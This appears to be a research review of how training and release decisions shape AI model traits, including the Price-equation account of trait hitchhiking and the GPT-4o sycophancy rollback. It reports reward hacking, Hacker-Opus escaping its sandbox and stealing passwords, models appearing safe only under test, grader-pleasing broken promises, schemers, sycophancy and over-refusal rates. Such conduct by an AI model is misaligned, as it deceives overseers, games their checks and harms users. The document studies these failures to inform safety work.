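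*Pressure Reveals Character* reaches a different conclusion. It covers 37 behaviours, including honesty and resistance to manipulation, and finds a general factor, meaning that one underlying score per model accounts for much of the pattern in its results. The disagreement may be partly due to method. The paper evaluates all 37 behaviours in the same framework, and a shared format or grader can make scores agree even when the behaviours are largely unrelated. When benchmarks are built separately, differences in format can instead hide a trait that they all measure.

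*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compared 13 of the company's models on 33 tests of behaviour such as deception, reward hacking and sycophancy. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is low but more than chance would produce, since randomly shuffled scores nearly always gave averages between −0.02 and 0.03. Adjusting for capability reduced it to 0.063. The researchers also predicted results on each test from the strongest common factor in the other 32, and these predictions had an average correlation of 0.288 with the actual results. There seems to be some general tendency towards good behaviour among these models, but a developer could not rely on one test to stand in for the others.

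### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

A model can avoid helping with harmful requests by refusing more often, but it may then refuse harmless requests too. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured this across 192 models and eight benchmarks. Item response theory comes from human testing and allows for differences between questions. It models the probability that a model gives the response a benchmark rewards as

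P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's level on the trait, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates models above and below that difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When θ equals b, the probability is one half.

Among the 134 models with complete data, θ estimates on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more harmful requests therefore tended to be less helpful with these harmless ones.

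Three factors together explained 77% of the variation between models, while a single factor explained 47%. The three factors were strictness in refusing, truthfulness and "contextual harm". Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. Contextual harm had a correlation of 0.65 with strictness but did not show the same trade-off with over-refusal, so some kinds of caution may reduce helpfulness less than others.

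The trade-off between safety and over-refusal makes sense if a model in effect rates how suspicious each request is and refuses those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Better judgement about which requests are harmful can help the model both refuse more harmful requests and answer more harmless ones. The negative correlation suggests that existing models differ a lot in their thresholds, but it doesn't suggest that a developer has to accept more over-refusal to make a model safer.

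Wang and colleagues did not find the trade-off in a smaller test. Among 17 models, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of −0.01 with over-refusal after adjusting for capability. But most of the models refused no more than 15% of the harmless prompts, which left little variation in over-refusal, and AgentHarm measures completed harm rather than refusals. Over-refusal also influences selection because it affects which model users prefer.

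### How training one behaviour changes others

Comparisons of finished models can't show what will happen when a developer trains a particular one. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model suggested that a bored user try expired medication and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In related work, a model trained to use 19th-century names for birds also expressed 19th-century views about women.

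The wider misbehaviour did not appear when the user had asked for insecure code for a cybersecurity class. It therefore seems to depend on what the code implied about its writer, not only on the code itself. One explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and later training strengthens one of them. In human writing, someone who secretly sabotages a customer's code is likely to have other unpleasant traits, while a teacher demonstrating a security flaw is not. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite supporting evidence from other researchers, who found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to toxic characters and increased misbehaviour by amplifying these patterns.

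Anthropic found a similar effect with reward hacking in 2025, in an experiment that thezvi describes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The researchers gave a pre-trained model hints about how to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage research and cooperate with malicious users. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the other behaviours, though it still learned to cheat.

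Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They described fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness, and generated realistic conversations that tested these traits in twelve fields. They used the conversations for 5% of one model's reinforcement learning and rewarded it for showing the traits. A comparison model had the same amount of training on the usual material. The first model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

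Fifteen broad traits overlap with much of what the 53 tests measure, so some improvement was likely. A stricter version of the experiment used only conversations about health and then tested the model on other subjects, where it improved on 17 of 19 tests. On impossible coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where higher means less cheating. Another control kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and the model showed no significant improvement on any of the ten tests checked. The conversations alone therefore did not produce the improvement without the reward for good behaviour.

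The trained model's refusal rate also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the tests of behaviour and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. The extra refusals don't explain all of the gains, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered. But they fit the finding that stricter models are less helpful with some harmless requests.

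A weak correlation between test scores across models does not rule out a strong correlated response to training. In the experiment, training improved scores on many tests at once, even though scores on the same tests were only weakly correlated across OpenAI's models. The experiment compared two models whose training differed in one respect, while finished models differ in many ways that push their scores in different directions. The correlations are also imprecise because they were estimated from 13 models.

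Bad behaviour does not always spread so widely. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on, taken from the company's real training material. They wanted to approximate what might happen if a developer did little to prevent reward hacking. In simulations, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its test environment, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' systems to find an answer key. A checkpoint from before this training never attacked systems without permission.

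Yet Hacker-Opus behaved well when there was no clear grader and no reward to gain. The researchers found no evidence that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but telling it in the prompt that its answer would be graded could lead it to help. Normal behavioural tests therefore gave little sign of how dangerous the model was on graded tasks.

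No experiment has yet shown why cheating spread to research sabotage in Anthropic's 2025 experiment but not in this one. The experiments used different starting models and training tasks, and the earlier model received hints about cheating. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Hacker-Opus may have treated cheating as part of passing its training, much as Betley and colleagues' model could treat insecure code as a class exercise.

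### Safety can change while capability barely does

Even harmless training can affect safety. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of six small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 1,000 ordinary questions and answers, translated into one of nine languages. They gave the models 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of the fine-tuning. They tested 357 models, including repeats and variations.

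Fine-tuning Google's Gemma-3-4B in English barely changed how often it complied with harmful English requests, but fine-tuning it in Portuguese quadrupled its compliance with harmful Portuguese requests. In many cases, the smaller Gemma-3-1B complied twice as often as before, while the smallest Qwen model usually complied less. Fine-tuning may have damaged the Qwen model, because it also complied with fewer harmless requests.

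These shifts had no consistent relationship with capability. Models that became more compliant tended to score higher on a short version of MMLU if they came from Gemma-3-1B, but lower if they came from Llama-3.2-1B. All six models were far smaller than leading chatbots, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them. But a company that fine-tunes an open model and checks only its exam scores could change the model's safety without noticing.

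Developers can also improve safety without losing capability. *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) reported that this training improved results on almost all its language tests. More recently, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods that reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, while largely preserving general capability. Jagadeesh and colleagues' model outperformed its comparison model by 4.7 percentage points on GPQA and by 7.1 on a software engineering benchmark.

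### Which correlations are stable enough for predictions?

A correlation between two traits helps predict how selecting for one will change the other if it holds in different samples of models and the next generation inherits it. Among the safety traits, the best candidate is the correlation between refusing harmful requests and refusing borderline harmless ones. It is strong, is based on more than a hundred models, and has a plausible mechanism. If a developer chose models one standard deviation stricter than average from a group like Fonseca Rivera and colleagues', those models would score about 0.7 standard deviations below average on answering borderline requests. Their successors would inherit this weakness unless the developer also trained them to tell the two kinds of request apart.

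Scores on different tests of the same capability also seem to rise and fall together reliably, as do scores on different tests of refusing harmful requests. Selecting models on one such test should improve results on similar ones.

The correlation between capability and safe behaviour as a whole is not yet stable enough to predict whether a market that rewards capability will make models safer or less safe. Its sign depends on the test, the scoring formula and the developer, and estimates from small groups of models have changed substantially as researchers added more models.

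Rewarding deception or cheating in training tends to produce other bad behaviour, and rewarding honesty tends to produce other good behaviour. How far these effects spread is harder to predict, and depends on how the training presents the behaviour and whether the model faces a grader. A developer that finds bad behaviour in either graded tasks or ordinary conversations would therefore need to test the other separately.

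## How can training strengthen a trait that nobody rewarded?

Reinforcement learning changes the probability of whole answers. If an answer is rewarded for being correct and is also flattering, the update makes flattery more likely along with correctness. Soubki and colleagues call such a trait a hitchhiker and worked out how to measure how much each training step strengthens or weakens it.

### How trait hitchhiking works

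The method gives each prompt-answer pair two numbers. The trait score, s, measures how strongly the answer shows the trait, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The weight, ω, is the probability of the answer after an update divided by its probability before, so an answer with a weight of 1.5 has become 50% more likely. This weight corresponds to fitness in the Price equation.

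Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct:

| Answer | Trait score | Probability before | Probability after | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| Correct and plain | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.50 |
| Wrong and plain | 0 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

Flattery did not affect the reward, so both correct answers grew by the same factor, yet average flattery rose from 0.20 to 0.30. The Price equation gives the same increase. The average of ω × s is 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.30, and subtracting the average weight (1) times the average trait score (0.20) leaves a covariance of 0.10. Flattery rose because two thirds of the correct answers contained it and none of the wrong ones did. If two thirds of the wrong answers had also been flattering, the average would have stayed the same.

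An answer's trait score stays the same during training, so the transmission term is zero and the covariance accounts for the whole change. The score is fixed for any trait that a researcher can read from the text, but not always for traits inside the network. Researchers can measure a concept as a direction in the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text, and training may rotate that direction. The same answer could then get a different score.

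### Three experiments

Soubki and colleagues first tested the idea in their toy system of prompts and answers. They gave each answer a random quality, which alone determined its chance of earning a reward, and then assigned a trait more often to either the good answers or the bad ones. Over 2,000 updates, the trait rose when it was more common among good answers and fell when it was more common among bad ones, although the reward was the same in both cases. The trait had no effect on reward by design, so this was what Sober calls selection of a trait rather than selection for it.

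Their next experiment used a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it on arithmetic questions with four options, each with a user's suggestion, such as "My guess is B". They rewarded the model for choosing the correct option, whatever the user suggested. The suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and another group of runs had no suggestions.

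To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model 512 other questions twice each, with a different wrong suggestion from the user each time. They checked how much more often the model picked a particular wrong option when the user had suggested it. A model that always copied the user would score 1, and one that ignored the user would score 0, no matter how bad it was at arithmetic.

Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were no suggestions, the effect at the end of training was close to zero. In every condition, the sum of the covariances over 100 updates was within 0.033 of the measured change.

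The pattern makes sense if the model was mostly guessing. It had at most 16 tokens for each answer, which left little room to work through the question. A guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying a suggestion that is right half the time doubles the average reward, while copying one that is right a quarter of the time gains nothing. Training didn't directly reward following suggestions, but following them was a good way to earn reward.

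This makes sycophancy in the experiment quite unlike the trait in the toy system. Training selected for following suggestions, and the habit carried over to questions where it could only do harm. The reward was accurate and never favoured a wrong answer. The problem came from the training questions, where agreeing with the user was correlated with being right. A developer could have removed that correlation by making the suggestions no better than chance.

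Such shortcuts can be hard to notice. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes models in four controlled environments that learned to appear safe only in situations that resembled tests, to overstate the correctness of their answers, or to alter a score field they could access. In some cases, the ordinary performance score held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also spread through further training.

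In their last experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked features inside a somewhat larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, as it trained on school mathematics problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into many separate features. From 32,768 features they chose 15 to follow: five more active in correct answers, five more active in wrong ones, and five with no link to correctness. They measured the features at one layer and trained only the layers after it, which kept the transmission term at zero.

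Features linked to correct answers generally became more active and those linked to wrong answers became less active, mostly within the first three to five of 20 updates. The model's accuracy kept improving after that. Across all features and updates, the changes predicted by the Price equation had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed changes.

The Price equation is true by definition, so the 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds. The weights compare the model before and after an update, so nobody can calculate them until the update has happened. The 0.98 does show that a manageable sample of answers is enough to estimate the terms well. The experiment's closest thing to a forecast is each feature's correlation with reward before training, which usually predicted the direction of the change but not its size or timing.

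Both language models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and their training was short. Each run of the suggestion experiment used 12,800 answers. By comparison, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week reinforcement learning run in which a model with 501 billion weights made over 100 million attempts at tasks. Freezing part of the network to measure it, as Soubki and colleagues did, may be impractical in a run like that.

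When a harmful trait is hitchhiking, they suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward:

new reward = task reward − λ × trait score

where λ sets how much the trait costs. This requires somebody to have thought of the trait and found a way to score it. It may also favour versions of the trait that the scorer misses. That problem is worst for a model's reasons for acting, since two models can give the same answers for different reasons.

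### Different motives can earn the same reward

The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed in 2025, is about those reasons. It applies selection to cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a network. A pattern gains influence when it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. Motives are cognitive patterns, so we can ask how fit a motive is, just as we can for an answer.

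Mallen and Shlegeris answer with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. On a coding task, the model's actions determine whether the code works and whether it passes the tests. The test results determine the reward, the reward changes the weights, and the new weights determine which patterns have influence once the developer deploys the model. That influence has further effects, such as money earned or power gained. A motive is fit if a model that had it would act in ways that cause the motive to be selected.

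Several kinds of motive pass this test. A fitness-seeker wants something close to selection itself. The best-known example is a reward-seeker, which wants a high reward. A schemer wants something further along the graph, such as a long-term goal of its own, and behaves well in training so that it survives to pursue that goal. A model could also have a mix of drives, such as a liking for passed tests and for tidy code, that together happen to produce highly rewarded behaviour.

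Developers usually hope that a model will sincerely want to do what they intended. That motive does as well in training as other motives only when the reward matches the developers' intentions. For example, if the tests for a coding task have a loophole, a model that cares about passing them will sometimes get more reward than one that cares about writing working code.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also distinguishes fitness-seekers that might care only about the return on a single action instead of the whole task. They would be just as useful in typical cases, but perhaps less likely to try to take over. Influence-seekers are harder to spot than reward-seekers, so a developer that trains away the fitness-seeking it notices may be left with influence-seekers or schemers. Soubki and colleagues' penalty could have the same effect.

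Developers may also be able to use the loose link between reward and motive. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that because training constrains motives less than actions, a model could keep good values even in an environment that rewards bad behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 experiment on reward hacking offers some support, since telling the model that cheating was acceptable kept the cheating from leading to other misbehaviour.

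### Why starting tendencies matter

When two motives earn the same reward, the one that was more common at the start tends to win. Geodesic, a research group that studies the state of models just before heavy reinforcement learning, shows why with a small mathematical model. Each strategy has a score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the strategy more likely. A training step changes the logit of strategy i in proportion to

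πᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where πᵢ is the strategy's current probability, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. The term in brackets is the strategy's advantage. The probability comes into the formula because a model learns more about strategies that it tries more often.

Suppose a model uses strategy A 10% of the time and strategy B 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. Either strategy earns 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.15 and both strategies have an advantage of 0.85. With a step size of 1, A's logit rises by 0.085 and B's by 0.0425. A goes from being twice as likely as B to about 2.09 times as likely. Geodesic proves that in the continuous version of this model the ratio keeps growing, as long as there is a worse strategy to displace. If fitness means growth in probability, equal rewards therefore don't give two strategies equal fitness.

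Chance also matters, because real training uses a limited sample of answers at each step. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with two strategies exactly equal often ended with one dominant, depending on which the model tried first. Larger samples and smaller steps reduced the effect.

A strategy with a higher reward can overcome a poor start. Geodesic gives the example of a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but can cheat on all of them, so honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.8 and cheating earns 1. If the model starts out making honest attempts 20% of the time and cheating 5% of the time, honest attempts initially gain probability about three times as fast. But once the model nearly always works honestly, its average reward is close to 0.8, so honest work has almost no advantage over the average, while cheating still has an advantage of 0.2. In this example, cheating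 eventually takes over whenever its starting probability is above zero. Honesty's head start only delays this, though a head start can decide the outcome between motives that earn equal rewards.

Geodesic also ran the model with motives in place of strategies. An aligned motive and a misaligned one succeeded equally often on the training tasks, but the misaligned one led to bad behaviour on other tasks. The runs looked identical throughout training, whichever motive came to dominate, and could be told apart only by behaviour on those other tasks.

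Geodesic presents this model, which has three options and a single task, as an aid to intuition, not as proof that language models behave the same way. There is some evidence that language models do make an early choice. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models that had already learned more than one way of reasoning. Reinforcement learning matched ways of reasoning to problems within about 40 steps, which quickly improved performance. Training on easy problems did little more than that, while training on harder ones also improved the reasoning itself.

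A strategy's reward can rise slowly with practice, so a clumsy strategy may lose to others early on even though it would have been the best one after a thousand attempts.

### Have models learned to seek reward?

A reward-seeker and a model that sincerely follows its developer's wishes behave alike whenever the reward matches those wishes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell them apart by changing what a model believes. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards. A model that earns high rewards without representing the grader doesn't count as reward-seeking.

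The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If a model gave equal weight to the grader and the leadership, its two copies would behave alike. The more their behaviour differs, the more weight the model gives to the grader relative to the leadership.

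Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but models tend to recognise that as a test. For example, when told that the grader and the user wanted different things, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and submitted the code that the user would prefer. Some of the invented preferences were also so odd that a model would probably not have believed them in a prompt.

The models were checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used.

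| Checkpoint | Broke promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint could be very honest, but its honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted. It often wrote this in its reasoning.

Later checkpoints might instead side more strongly with anyone the documents describe, simply because they absorb documents better. Højmark and colleagues provide a useful check with 14 coding evaluations in which the documents attributed harmless preferences, such as using double quotation marks, to different parties. The influence of the grader's preferences grew over the run on average, though more on some evaluations than others. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little.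 A general improvement in absorbing documents should have affected both comparisons.

They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, before and after training that taught it to hack rewards. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Learning specific ways of cheating seems to have made the model more responsive to graders' preferences in general, much as Hacker-Opus's misbehaviour carried over from one graded task to another.

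OpenAI found that during capabilities training, o3 wrote more in its reasoning about how a situation was graded or overseen, in games as well as in tests of capability and alignment. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asked for an odd number, but the late checkpoint could see that a grader rewarded even numbers, and it gave an even number. Written reasoning is an incomplete measure of what a model believes about grading, since a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. In targeted tests, o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of cases but took the action the grader favoured in 39–42%.

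The finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both results can be right, because the models were trained differently, with different graders. Together they mean that reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks isn't enough by itself to produce measurable reward-seeking.

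### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Training runs can differ in how varied their tasks are. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that aims to identify which pressures in training made a trait more common and to measure each one. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

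If a developer spends 1,000 training updates on one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. Spreading the updates over 100 kinds of task reduces that to about ten for each such trick. But a habit of working out what the grader wants could be useful in all 100, and reinforcing it on one task may strengthen it on the others.

The post *Physics of RL* turns this into a mathematical model, building on the behavioral selection model. It divides attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, and tracks how skilled each kind is, how fast it improves and how far the improvement transfers to other environments. On a single task, reward-seeking comes to dominate if it starts out more skilled and the other kind doesn't catch up too fast, or if it improves quickly enough to overtake. With many tasks, improvement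 on each one also strengthens reward-seeking on the others. In simulations, reward-seeking could start out much rarer and still dominate if there were enough environments. The number needed grew roughly as a power of how rare reward-seeking was at the start.

These results depend on assumptions that the post describes as strong and unrealistic. Reward-seeking must give an advantage on average and transfer at least as well as local skills do, and neither is certain. A model can learn highly rewarded actions without any concept of reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every training task.

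Readers raised further objections in the comments. One wanted the theoretical model to account for how hard a skill is to learn. If working out what the grader rewards only helps an AI model that can already do the task, training might do better to improve its ability at the task. Another objection was that many general skills, such as arithmetic, transfer well, and most are harmless. Varied training should therefore favour general strategies of every kind, and the argument doesn't single out reward-seeking unless it increases reward by an unusual amount.

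The author replied to a third reader that the post contrasts taking actions that earn reward with thinking about the grading process and optimising for it, and that a reward-seeker might still behave well. The reader objected that this contrast confuses whether a model plans ahead with whether it regards the grading process as something it can influence. For example, a health assistant whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps could draw up an elaborate plan to force the user to exercise without considering its own reward signal.

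One commenter responded to the behavioral selection model, which had not allowed for the reward from some motives rising faster than the reward from others. The commenter thought it was probably better to separate a motive from how quickly its skills can be learned. This separation also fits the slow improvement in *Select and Improve*, which a model with fixed rewards would not capture.

If the prediction is right, varying the training tasks, a standard remedy for shortcuts, could backfire. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known game-playing agent that was supposed to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right. Moving the coin would expose that mistake, because running right would stop earning rewards. Varied tasks don't expose a reward-seeker in the same way, because it works out what each grader rewards and does that.

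The o3 results can't show whether variety matters, because later checkpoints of a single run have also had more training. *Physics of RL* proposes a more direct experiment. Researchers would first fine-tune a model to reason about reward some of the time, then train some copies on one environment each and others on progressively larger sets of environments. If variety has the predicted effect, a weaker starting tendency to reason about reward should be enough for reward-seeking to take over as the sets grow.

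## What do developers select for when they decide which model to release?

Each training run produces several checkpoints, and developers often do several runs. Staff test some of these versions and use the results to decide whether to release, repair or withhold one. The traits this process favours depend on how the test results affect that decision.

Developers rank versions of a model on some traits, such as coding ability, where a higher score always improves a version's chances of release. Other traits only have to reach a threshold. For example, a version that helps with too many dangerous requests fails, but one that is far safer than required has no advantage over one that just passes. Selection can also change traits that nobody measures, if they are correlated with traits that developers do measure.

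Developers may measure a trait without using the result to decide whether to release a model. In early 2025, OpenAI treated scores for mathematics, coding and conversation as estimates of how useful a model would be. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Staff also tested for deception and for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, but they used these results more to track progress than to decide whether to launch.

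### Choosing among checkpoints

Choosing the best checkpoint from a single run may help less than it seems to. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied 75 fine-tuning runs on open models with up to 14 billion weights. Each run produced 10 to 31 checkpoints, and in the median run the best scored 3.5 percentage points higher than the worst.

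That gap was hard to exploit. In 60 runs on mathematics, the researchers picked the checkpoint that answered the most questions correctly in a validation set of about 300, then tested it on new questions. It scored only 0.01 points higher than the run's last checkpoint (95% interval −0.33 to 0.35). A checkpoint that comes first on a limited set of questions owes part of its score to luck, which does not carry over to other questions. Selecting with 300 questions instead of 32 improved the score by 0.32 points. Another common method, keeping the checkpoint that best predicts the text of the reference answers, did 0.70 points worse than keeping the last one.

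These runs used small training sets, and all the checkpoints in a run shared the same data and training method. Models trained on different data or with different methods can differ much more, so a developer's choice among runs probably matters more than the choice among checkpoints within a run.

### A model that failed its developers' own rule

Large developers rarely publish the exact rule they use to choose a model. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) published theirs in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, which describes a small Tamil chat model that they built, along with a predecessor, for about $13,900 in computing credits and paid services. They fixed the rule before the pilot runs, and it compared each checkpoint with a preview model that the public had tried for four days.

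| Test | Requirement | Result for the late checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Translation in both directions | No more than 1 point below the preview model | Passed |
| Use of tools | No worse than the preview model | Passed |
| Replies to people in distress | No failures | Passed |
| Questions about the model's identity | No failures | Failed one question |
| General conversation | Within 2 points of the best eligible checkpoint, choosing the earliest | Step 700 came first |

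No checkpoint was eligible for release. From step 700 to the end of the run, every checkpoint failed the same identity question by accepting a user's false claim that it had earlier called itself Gemma, a Google model. The team waived the question and released step 700, which still has the fault.

The fault is a minor case of sycophancy. The team could not have avoided it by choosing a different late checkpoint, because every late checkpoint had it, and selection can only remove a fault that some candidates lack. The alternatives were to train again, accept an earlier checkpoint with other failures, or release nothing.

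The team had previously enforced its rules more strictly. An earlier run produced a model that was better at conversation than the preview model, but the team rejected it because it scored 47.6 on translation into Tamil, compared with the preview model's 54.3. The team also rejected all four checkpoints of a repair run for failing a tool-use requirement.

For the final check, an AI judge compared step 700 with two earlier models on 100 unseen prompts. The rule required the judge to clearly prefer step 700 to both. The judge preferred step 700 to the preview model on 52 prompts and the preview model on 23, but it had no clear preference between step 700 and the model the team had rejected for poor translation. The team still released step 700. Kumaresan and colleagues list this decision and the waiver among five departures from their written plans.

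AI judges are also inconsistent. In an earlier test, the judge marked the same 100 replies four times and rated between 46 and 57 usable. A lead of two or three replies could therefore have come from this inconsistency alone.

The rule set no threshold for following instructions about format or length. On one test of this skill, the released model fully complied with 12.1% of prompts, down from 15.3% for the preview model, but the two scored nearly the same on another test.

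### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI released HH, a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the model had done well on the traits OpenAI ranked, but OpenAI had set no threshold for sycophancy. The update flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Each change in the update, including the new reward from users' ratings and the changes to memory, had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together the changes may have made the model more sycophantic, partly by weakening its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

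An example shows how adding a reward can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer loses 0.3 points on the main reward but gains 0.5 from users' ratings. If the main reward has 90% of the weight and users' ratings have 10%, flattery changes the total by 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.22, so training discourages it. If the main reward's weight falls to 60% and the scores stay the same, the change is 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.02, so training encourages it.

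Before the launch, the new version generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. Staff were also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process.

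Expert testers, the last safeguard, did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing, as some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few subjective remarks. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

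The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff knew that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a fuller account on 2 May, it also cited the missing tests and the way the changes had interacted. Longer trials would help if people tire of flattery or come to distrust it, but not if they keep liking it.

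OpenAI also committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good and the evidence of a problem is indirect or comes only from testers' impressions. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some models before launch.

The sycophancy tests let the company block a release over a trait it did not previously measure. Giving more weight to testers' impressions may be more useful, because an experienced tester can notice a fault that nobody has thought to measure. But this is harder to enforce, because the company must still decide how much unease among testers should stop a release.

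### Picking the best of many private variants

Developers can also use a public leaderboard to choose among versions. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two models without knowing which is which, and their votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a developer could submit several private variants, see their scores, and publish only the best.

In a simulation, a developer that tested 20 variants of a model with an average score of 1,200 could expect the best variant to score about 50 points higher than a single submission. A weaker family of models could also overtake a better one if its developer tested many variants and the rival developer submitted only one.

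The size of the boost follows from basic statistics. If the variants' scores have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then

expected best score = μ + σe

where e depends only on the number of variants. It is 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.25 for fifty, so the first few variants help most. A boost of 50 points from twenty variants implies a standard deviation of about 27. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a lead of 50 points would win about 57% of comparisons, leaving aside ties.

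Not all of this boost is false. Some variants really do give answers that voters prefer, while others only happened to get favourable votes. The part that survives fresh voting is

real gain = reliability × apparent gain

where reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between variants. This is the breeder's equation in another form. If half the variance is luck, the winning variant is really only 25 points better than average, and its score should fall by about 25 points when new users vote.

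A leaderboard can remove the part due to luck by discarding the private votes and scoring the published model only on new ones. The other 25 points would remain, and whether they are unfair is a matter of judgement. A developer that tries twenty variants and releases the best has made a model that voters like more, and any developer with the money could do the same if the leaderboard gave everyone equal access. But the score then reflects how many variants the developer tried more than how good its models usually are. The search also selects for anything that wins votes, which may include flattery.

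### A trait that the release tests missed

Tests for misbehaviour can miss the kinds that matter. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI had found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in Astra as in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

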